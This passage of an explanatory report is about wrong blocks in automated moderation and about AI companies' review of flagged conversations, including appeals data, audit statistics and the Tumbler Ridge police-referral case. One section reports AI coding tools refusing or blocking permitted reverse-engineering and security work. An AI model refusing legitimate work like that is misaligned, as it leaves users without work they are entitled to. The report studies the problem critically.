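Only reviews produce labels, so the classifier's errors among automatic blocks stay unknown and can grow without anyone noticing. If a new slang phrase pushes 40 more harmless conversations a day over the blocking threshold, wrong blocks double, but queue depth and the confirmation rate stay the same.

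Retraining may not help. If the operator trains the next version only on reviewed cases, the training data contain no high-scoring examples showing that the phrase is harmless. If the operator adds every automatic block to the data as a violation, the classifier learns that the phrase breaks a rule. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

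Wrong blocks that never reach the queue have no labels, and neither do violations that the filter misses. Other users may see and report a missed violation, but usually only the blocked user knows about a wrong block. The operator can learn about wrong blocks by hearing appeals, auditing a random sample of blocks, or letting through a few cases that the filter would block and watching what happens.

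### What appeals find

Appeals take platforms relatively little effort because users pick out the suspicious blocks themselves. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, so platforms may not leave them entirely to software. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

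That does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because the overturn rate depends heavily on who complains. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) includes these EU figures for the first half of 2025:

| | Removals | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Overturn rate | Restored per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary posts | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35% | 3.3% |
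| Posts removed for adult nudity | 2.88 million | 396,000 | 218,000 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Posts removed for hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 22,800 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Posts removed for cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 41,400 | 38,700 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Accounts | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23% | 0.8% |

Facebook overturned 12% of contested removals for hateful conduct and 94% for cybersecurity, yet it restored about 2.5% of the removed posts in each category. Users had contested 21% of the hateful conduct removals but only 3% of the cybersecurity removals. These ratios are approximate, since some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.

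Meta also publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages had rates above the overall figure, probably because that figure covers more than posts in an identified language. A high rate may mean that the software is worse in that language or that its speakers complain more. Meta cautions that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

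Appeals are more useful for detecting problems than for measuring them. Meta monitors the number of appeals against its automated tools' decisions and the share that succeed. If the figures for an AI tool look abnormal, Meta sends a sample of the tool's recent decisions to reviewers, or retires the tool if it is clearly broken.

### Anthropic's account bans

The number of accounts that Anthropic bans rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic (2026) counts 11.4 million bans from January to June. The company's earlier reports, Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025), give figures for two previous half-years:

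| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but successful appeals grew 25-fold. At the old overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. The simplest explanation is that the bans became less accurate. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company detects violations with classifiers built from Claude models, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. One faulty classifier could cause many wrong bans in a short time.

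The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic's help page lists repeated usage-policy violations, accounts created from unsupported locations, and terms-of-service violations as reasons for a ban, but the published totals do not separate them. Suppose Anthropic overturns 3% of appeals against usage-policy bans and 20% of appeals against location bans, because a traveller can look like someone in an unsupported country. If appeals against location bans grew from 2% to 45% of these appeals, the overall overturn rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6% without either kind of ban becoming less accurate.

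The mix of people who appeal may also have changed. Someone who opens thousands of accounts with a script is unlikely to contest each ban. If such accounts made up more of the bans in 2026, a larger share of banned ordinary users must have appealed to keep the overall appeal rate near 3.5%, and ordinary users are more likely to have a good case. Facebook's account closures also drew complaints in 3.5% of cases, and nearly all of those closures fell under its account integrity rules, which cover fake accounts.

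Finally, Anthropic may have judged appeals differently, for example by giving reviewers more time or by reversing a whole group of bans after finding a fault. Delays also affect the rate. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, 14% of the decided ones had succeeded.

The 0.37% figure is closer to a minimum for the share of bans that were wrong, because about 96.5% of the bans drew no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the ones users appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts instead of 42,000. The true number is probably between the two, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

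### Outside dispute bodies

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body's decision is not binding, but the platform has to engage with it in good faith. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

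Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could review the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Most of those cases were complaints about content that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed and 35% of the account suspensions, which numbered fewer than 150.

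In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, and the Centre ruled in the user's favour by default. Counting these as platform errors would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had judged whether the platform was right. Most of these cases involved account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, so very few suspended users got an independent review.

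The process is also slow, taking 65 days on average. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a nude photograph, although the nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules. Meta restored it in March 2026 after the Centre ruled for the photographer.

People who take a dispute to an outside body are even less typical of blocked users than those who appeal to the platform, but that body's decisions can show the platform which rules to check first. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65% of the removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services, compared with 45% of those for hate speech.

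### How to audit automatic blocks

In a random audit, every block has the same chance of selection, whether or not the user complained. If reviewers check *n* blocks and find that a share *s* of them are wrong, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

In the running example, the service makes about 8,850 automatic blocks in 30 days. Suppose reviewers check 400 of them and find that 52, or 13%, are wrong. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 9.7% and 16.3%, or about 860 to 1,440 wrong blocks in the month. At 4 minutes per block, the audit takes about 27 hours.

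Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. An operator that splits its sample across five languages to get separate results has only 80 reviews for each, with a margin of about 7 points.

Rare errors require much larger samples:

| True share of wrong blocks | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Reviews to estimate the share to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
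| 10% | 29 | 550 |
| 1% | 299 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 61,000 |

At 4 minutes each, 61,000 reviews would take about 4,070 hours, or a year's work for three employees if each has 1,380 hours for cases, as in the staffing example. If a smaller audit of *n* random cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 cases without an error, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 114,000 people wrongly banned in 11.4 million bans.

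Anthropic could narrow the range for its bans by checking a random sample of 2,000. If 3% were wrong, the interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.7%, or roughly 260,000 to 430,000 wrong bans. At 15 minutes per ban, checking the sample would take 500 hours. Anthropic's published figures include no such audit.

Auditors' mistakes distort the estimated error rate most when wrong blocks are rare. Suppose 1% of blocks are wrong, and auditors misjudge 2% of the cases they see. They would report an error rate of about 3%, mostly because they mistook correct blocks for wrong ones. If 10% of blocks were wrong, the same auditors would report 11.6%, which is proportionally much closer to the true rate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label each item in the company's audits of removed posts, with a third deciding if they disagree.

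An audit corrects only the wrong blocks it finds, which in the example is 52 of more than a thousand. It helps more users if the mistakes have something in common. If 30 of the 52 involve the same slang phrase, an engineer can correct the classifier and reverse every block caused by that phrase.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta decided that it was removing too much content. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence from its systems before taking a post down, and would rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind the change: one or two in ten of the millions of removals Meta made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

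By mid-2025, Meta had cut its weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen much less. It was about one in ten worldwide, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, it was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram.

These results are compatible because a higher threshold also reduces the number of removals. If removals fell from 100 to 36 and the share of wrong ones fell from 15% to 10%, mistakes would fall 76%, from 15 to 3.6. The comparison is rough because the later figures are global and may treat spam differently.

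Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both.

Meta's audit also gives a rough idea of how many mistakes appeals miss. If one in ten of Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals in the first half of 2025 was wrong, about 2.4 million were mistakes. Facebook restored 786,000 posts after complaints, so appeals corrected at most about a third of those mistakes.

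A higher threshold can also leave more violations online. Meta therefore estimates how often people see violating content, and it reports little change in most categories. Exceptions in the first half of 2026 included violent and graphic content, which rose by about 0.05 percentage points as a share of views on both platforms. Meta attributes this to real-world events, and outsiders cannot check whether the higher thresholds contributed. Higher thresholds also do not prevent software faults. Meta acknowledged that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

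### Error rates that platforms report in the EU

The largest platforms now have to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a common EU format. Precision is the share of the system's blocks that are right, and recall is the share of violations that it catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports, which cover July to December 2025. The results include:

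| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of wrong blocks. In the running example, a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate, because only 0.1% of conversations are violations. The relevant figure is precision, the share of blocks that were correct. On these numbers, about 4% of Facebook's automated blocks and 14% of YouTube's were wrong.

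However, the platforms probably did not all measure the same thing. Facebook's 96% is almost exactly 100% minus the 4.1% of automated actions that Meta reversed in the previous half-year, so it may count only mistakes that Meta corrected. Meta's own audit, which also covers removals by people, gives a figure of about 90%.

TikTok's figures have a similar problem. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. These percentages match the recall and precision in the table. But the first covers only violations TikTok found, so it doesn't show how many it missed. The remaining 2.4% would amount to about 2.3 million mistakes among the roughly 98 million uploads that TikTok removed automatically in the EU in the first half of 2026.

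Outsiders cannot run their own audit because they cannot see the posts. The eight platforms in the comparison sent 630 million statements of reasons to a public EU database for the second half of 2025, but these contain only descriptive data. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions in the database as fully automated, although both reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere. Researchers therefore cannot even use the database to count the blocks that no person checked.

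### Letting a small sample through

Sometimes an auditor can't tell whether a block was right, because the block stopped the behaviour that would have shown it. Suppose a service closes 10,000 new accounts a month because they look like spammers' accounts. Many have sent only two or three harmless messages, and rereading those doesn't show whether the account would have gone on to send spam.

The operator could leave a random 1% of these accounts open and limit each to ten messages a day. If 15 of the 100 accounts behave normally for a month, about 15% of the closures were probably wrong, with an interval from 8% to 22%. Each account in the sample represents 100 closures, so the estimate is about 1,500 wrong closures for the month.

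The other 85 accounts could send up to 850 spam messages a day to people who never agreed to take part. This method is acceptable only if the likely harm is mild and reversible and staff can close an account as soon as abuse starts. Operators should never use it for threats, child abuse or help with weapons. If a reviewer can judge the blocked content directly, an audit gives the same information without exposing anyone.

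Testing a new automated tool before launch is safer because it exposes nobody to additional harm, since the posts would have stayed up without the tool anyway. Before fully launching a tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, records what it would have done, and has reviewers check those decisions against current content. The results become less reliable after launch, when people change how they write to get around the tool.

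### Blocked reverse engineering in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, users of AI coding tools complained that the tools were blocking reverse engineering, which means studying a finished program or device to work out how it functions. Many were using Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that has an AI agent extract and read a device's software. People had used it to remove ads from smart TVs and to revive gadgets their makers had abandoned.

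The news site 404 Media reported the complaints on 10 November. According to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises that report, Anthropic's Claude Code refused to decompile programs, and OpenAI warned or banned some users of its coding agent, Codex. One user lost an account after working on Samsung TVs. Another received a warning for "Cyber Abuse" after a security review of their own code.

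On 26 October the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was coming. The boundary is difficult because the same steps can show an owner what a TV sends to its manufacturer and show an attacker how to break into it. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it blocked or whether it will restore them.

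Claude's refusals had more than one cause. In late October, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions to stop it from recreating existing games, an employee confirmed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026). He invited developers to send him mistaken refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* also lists complaints unrelated to copying games: Claude refused to analyse a Windows crash file and to remove unwanted software from a TV. Cybersecurity safeguards probably caused several of these, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash*.

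One developer, who makes digital versions of board games, reported that Claude Code kept working after the new rule appeared and refused only when asked whether the rule applied. New sessions then continued with the same code. A refusal like this comes from an instruction rather than a classifier, so a log of classifier blocks may not include it. An audit of wrong blocks has to sample the model's own refusals too.

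Public complaints cannot give an error rate. Outsiders cannot check what a banned user did, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* notes there is no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking triggered the restrictions. Other users leave without appealing. The security researcher Matt Brown, for example, is buying hardware to run open-weight models himself because the large companies' rules can change without warning.

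A random audit might have found the problem before users complained, but only if reviewers recorded what each block was about. Suppose 2% of all cybersecurity blocks concern reverse engineering and 80% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 11.4%, which an audit of 400 blocks could not reliably distinguish from 10%. But the sample would include about eight reverse engineering blocks, about six of them wrong, which would be enough reason to check more.

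## How AI companies review flagged conversations

When a user tells a chatbot about plans to hurt someone, blocking the reply or closing the account may not protect the victim, so the company also has to decide whether to warn anyone. In February 2026, a user whose account OpenAI had closed eight months earlier killed eight people in Canada, and OpenAI has since had to explain how it makes this decision.

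### From a flag to a police referral

In April 2026, OpenAI described its procedure for conversations about violence. It has four stages:

1. Automated systems look for signs of a violation. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with known forbidden ones.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange in context. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, ban the user or pass the case on.
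3. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it in more depth and rate the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most bans for violence never get past the second stage and remain a matter between OpenAI and the user.

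A reviewer deciding whether to ban a user has to judge from the conversation whether the user broke a rule, but referring a user to the police requires the company to predict what that person will do next. A user who writes violent role-play for days may break the rules and be no danger to anyone, so a reviewer who recognises every violation can still misjudge who is dangerous. Wrong referrals are also harder to correct than wrong bans, which users can appeal, because a police visit can't be undone.

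OpenAI has not listed its structured criteria. They evidently include the target, means and timing of an attack, because the company says it can refer a user even if the user has not explicitly discussed these.

### Alerts within an hour

In May 2026, OpenAI added a way to warn someone other than the police. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of specially trained people reviews every case before an alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under one hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the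 general reason and no text from the chat.

A mistaken alert does much less harm than a mistaken police referral. The user chose the contact, the message discloses little, and the contact only has to check in. Reviewers can therefore send an alert on weaker evidence. During the review, ChatGPT still points to helplines and encourages the user to contact the trusted person directly.

Meeting the one-hour target requires reviewers on duty day and night. OpenAI has not said how many alerts it reviews, but the running example can give a rough idea of the staffing. Suppose 100 of the example's 1,000,000 daily conversations need such a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. That is 25 hours of work a day, slightly more than one person on duty around the clock can do. With two on duty, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 6 minutes. About 2% of cases would wait more than 45 minutes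 and so typically miss the target. On the earlier assumptions about holidays and breaks, keeping two people on duty requires 13 employees, who would be busy for about half of their time on duty.

Covering several languages makes the target much more expensive to meet. If the 100 alerts are split equally among five languages and each reviewer reads only one, the service needs five people on duty, and therefore 32 employees, to meet the target just as often. Reviewers can fill idle time with appeals and other cases that can wait, as long as they stop when an alert arrives.

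OpenAI says it strives to review alerts within an hour, but doesn't specify whether that means on average or in nearly every case. The difference matters for suicide risk because a team could average 30 minutes and still leave one alert in twenty unread until the morning.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

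On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

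By the measures in the earlier sections, the review queue worked. The classifier flagged one account among hundreds of millions, people read the conversations, and OpenAI acted on them within the month. More reviewers or a shorter queue would probably not have changed the outcome, because staff had already read the case and the disagreement was over what to do about it.

The ban gave little protection. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A ban also removes a user's access to a tool without alerting anyone near them that something is wrong.

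The rule change may have come before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date and did not get an answer. If the new criteria were in force by the end of 2025, reviewing recently banned accounts again could have led to a referral in time. An operator that relaxes a referral rule should therefore apply the new rule to old cases that fell just short of the previous one.

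The Canadian government later asked for such a check. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. In the running example, rereading a year's flags would take 104 employees a full year, as much work as the first review. If 1% of the flags concerned violence, one employee could reread the violence flags in about a year, or a team of twelve in about a month.

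### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

Seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting or their families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who had been present sued on 2 September. British Columbia sued later that month. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things. By November there were 41 lawsuits.

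OpenAI admits that its system flagged the account, that people reviewed it, that it banned the user without telling the police, and that it missed the second account. The account of the staff debate comes from the Wall Street Journal. The parties dispute most of the rest:

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the conversations look in June 2025? | Investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the police | The case did not meet the company's threshold for a referral |
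| Who decided against a referral? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved, and public relations played no part |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | Yes, once its own staff had seen the danger | No, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |
| Was ChatGPT a defective product? | Yes, because it accepted and reinforced violent thinking | It is an online service and not a product |

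*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one complaint makes the claim about Lehane only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

The question about psychotherapists comes from California law, which can require them to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI made this argument when it asked the court in November to dismiss the lawsuits, and also argued that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers added that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that account use had fallen from about 30 messages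 a day to about three in the months before the attack. If these claims are right, they support the view that the attack was hard to predict from the chats, but they do not settle whether the June 2025 messages justified calling the police.

The public may soon be able to assess some of this evidence. On 3 December 2026, the judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked her to keep them sealed. On 17 December, she is due to hear the company's request to move the case to British Columbia.

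A lawyer's column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that OpenAI's threshold is an internal rule, so the law may have required the company to report a case that fell below it. The court has to decide whether the company set its threshold where a careful company would have. The column also warns that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous conversations, because looking may increase their legal responsibility. A company that looks may face a privacy claim if it reports a user and a negligence claim if it doesn't. The column recommends settling in advance who decides and on what grounds, and keeping a record of each decision that nobody can alter later.

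### When a reviewer reverses a correct flag

In another lawsuit, the plaintiff claims that a reviewer wrongly overruled a correct automated decision. In a court declaration, Doe (2026) describes a man who used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her friends and colleagues. OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". It first upheld the ban, then reversed it a day later. He continued producing the reports after he got the account back.

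According to the complaint described in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a member of the safety team reviewed the account and judged its suspension a mistake, although the user's chats named people he was targeting. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faces four felony charges.

If the complaint is accurate, the reviewer may have checked whether the man was working on weapons, found that he was not, and closed the case. A flag can give the wrong reason and still point to a dangerous user. Reviewers therefore need a way to record that the reason was wrong but the case needs more attention. If they can only "uphold" or "reverse" a flag, they may clear a user who is a threat for a different reason.

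### What the number of referrals can show

Mint, which also retells Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 law enforcement referrals a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 in that quarter. At that pace, it would make at least 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The increase shows that OpenAI now contacts the police much more often. It does not show why, because the company has not published the number of cases it reviewed. Two very different changes could produce the same result. The figures for investigated cases in this table are invented:

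| Possible explanation | Investigated per quarter, before | Investigated per quarter, now | Share referred, before | Share referred, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection finds more cases | 60 | 2,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The threshold for a referral is lower | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

In both rows, referrals rise from 6 a quarter to 200. In the first row, investigators judge cases as they did before, so an account like Van Rootselaar's, which had already reached them, would still not go to the police, while in the second row it might. O'Leary's letter suggests that the threshold fell, but growth in the number of users, better detection and the reassessment of old cases may all have contributed to the rise.

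The two counts may also cover different things. Unnamed people gave the earlier one to a newspaper, and OpenAI gave the later one itself. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes the 200 referrals as cases of credible and imminent attack planning. But OpenAI may count other threats as well, since one of the two news reports it linked to as evidence that referrals help is about cyberstalking in Florida.

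The other report concerns a farmer in Brazil accused by the authorities of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. A court released the man on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts the start of his detention around 20 June, so the referral was probably not one of the 200 made between July and September.

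The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection matters for every referral, whether or not this accusation is true, because the police need the same context as OpenAI's reviewers. A sentence that looks like a plan may be the user's answer to a question in a story that ChatGPT was helping to write.

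Judging whether OpenAI's referrals to the police were right would require data on outcomes, not just the number of cases reviewed and referred. Such data could include how often the police found a real danger, and how often a user whom OpenAI had reviewed but not referred later attacked someone.

### Earlier warnings and unneeded police visits

OpenAI's staff disagreed about referrals well before the shooting. According to Mint, employees from several departments met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to work out criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users, a view Altman had also expressed inside the company.

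Two of the cases show how hard it is to decide whether to report a user. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his classmates for hours at a time and had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has not hurt anyone. That does not prove the decision was right, since a teenager with a one-in-ten chance of attacking would also most likely have done nothing so far.

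The main argument for earlier warnings is that the police can combine a chat with other information. SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026) reports that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. An OpenAI reviewer would not normally know this, and the officers did not know about the chats. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police should judge whether a threat is credible. But the earlier visits did not prevent the shooting, and nobody has shown that a report about the chats would have.

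OpenAI has pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown compares chat monitoring to the automated search for child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath. He expects stricter reporting to catch more innocent users too. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, leaving neither the chatbot nor a reviewer able to steer them towards help.

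In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, who leads a Canadian privacy organisation, questions how far the state should compel private companies to work on its behalf. Her objection would apply even if every referral were accurate.

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 900 million users would attempt a mass attack in a given year. The automated systems flag 45 of them and one in 10,000 other users, about 90,000 people. Reviewers then refer 36 of the 45 attackers and only 1% of the others. The company would make 936 referrals, close to OpenAI's present pace, and 900 of them would be for people who were not going to attack anyone. If police visits stopped a quarter of the 36 referred attackers, the referrals would prevent nine attacks, and police would make 100 unneeded visits for each attack prevented.

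Most people would probably accept that tradeoff. Now suppose the reviewers lower the threshold, so that they refer 43 of the attackers and 10% of the others. The police would prevent one or two more attacks a year and make 8,100 more unneeded visits, or about 4,600 for each additional attack prevented. People who agree about the value of privacy and of lives could still disagree about where to set the threshold, because they would have to guess these numbers. Attacks are so rare that no company has enough cases to calibrate it.

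Some of these visits would still be useful, because some of the 900 would need help and a few might be dangerous in other ways. The police would also need to sort the referrals, creating another review queue. At the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, a YouTube representative testified that reporting all the hate speech it removes would be impractical. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* gives the volume of removals as the reason. Hate speech is much more common than credible threats to kill, so its volume is a reason to select cases carefully rather than report none.

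Outside experts could decide which flagged conversations go to the police, instead of the company deciding or the police receiving all of them. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, Altman and the minister reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. These experts could see cases from several companies and learn from the outcomes, but more people would read private chats. OpenAI's Brian Fishman testified at the Southport Inquiry that experts on the legal team currently make the judgement calls.

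### What other companies publish

Companies disclose different parts of their human review, which makes them difficult to compare. Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. It has also said how long it keeps traffic on its most capable models and that it logs staff access to that traffic. Google has for years warned users in the privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations. OpenAI has faced much of the outside pressure over police referrals. When the Canadian minister questioned the company in February 2026, his government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their procedures, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

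Some of what companies publish about "human review" is unrelated to safety flags. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real conversations to rate the chatbot's answers from one to seven. They do not see usernames, and a filter removes names and addresses, though it misses some personal details. The setting that makes chats available for this work is on by default for OpenAI's consumer plans. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Anthropic also has people read chats to improve its models, but only if the user has turned on the relevant setting.

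In a safety review, by contrast, a reviewer reads the conversation because of what the user wrote, and can close the account or start a police referral. If a company tells users only that "people may review your chats", they cannot tell which kind of review it means.

### What remains undisclosed

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. In the same period, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data, up from 10 in the previous half-year. The authorities initiate these requests, unlike referrals, which come from the company.

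For the review of violent conversations, the April description of the process and the transparency page contain none of the following figures:

| Undisclosed figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Cases flagged, reviewed and investigated | Whether referrals rose because of wider detection or a lower threshold |
| Confirmation rate | How many flagged users had broken no rule |
| Queue depth and turnaround time | Whether staff read a threat within an hour or after a week |
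| Reviewers on duty, by language | Whether a threat in Estonian gets the same attention as one in English |
| Outcomes of referrals | How many led the police to a real danger, and how many to an unneeded visit |
| Violence by users whom staff reviewed but did not refer | How often the threshold was too high |

A company has a reason to keep the details of its referral criteria private, since people could use them to word threats that avoid referral. That reason does not apply to most of the table. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a median turnaround time or a yearly total of investigated cases.

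OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to reporting particular measurements, such as referrals by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The number of ended chats matters because OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* adds that several such endings can lead to a temporary suspension. Unless OpenAI also has people check a sample of these conversations, it will not know how many of the users were just writing fiction.

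## Human review in clinical AI

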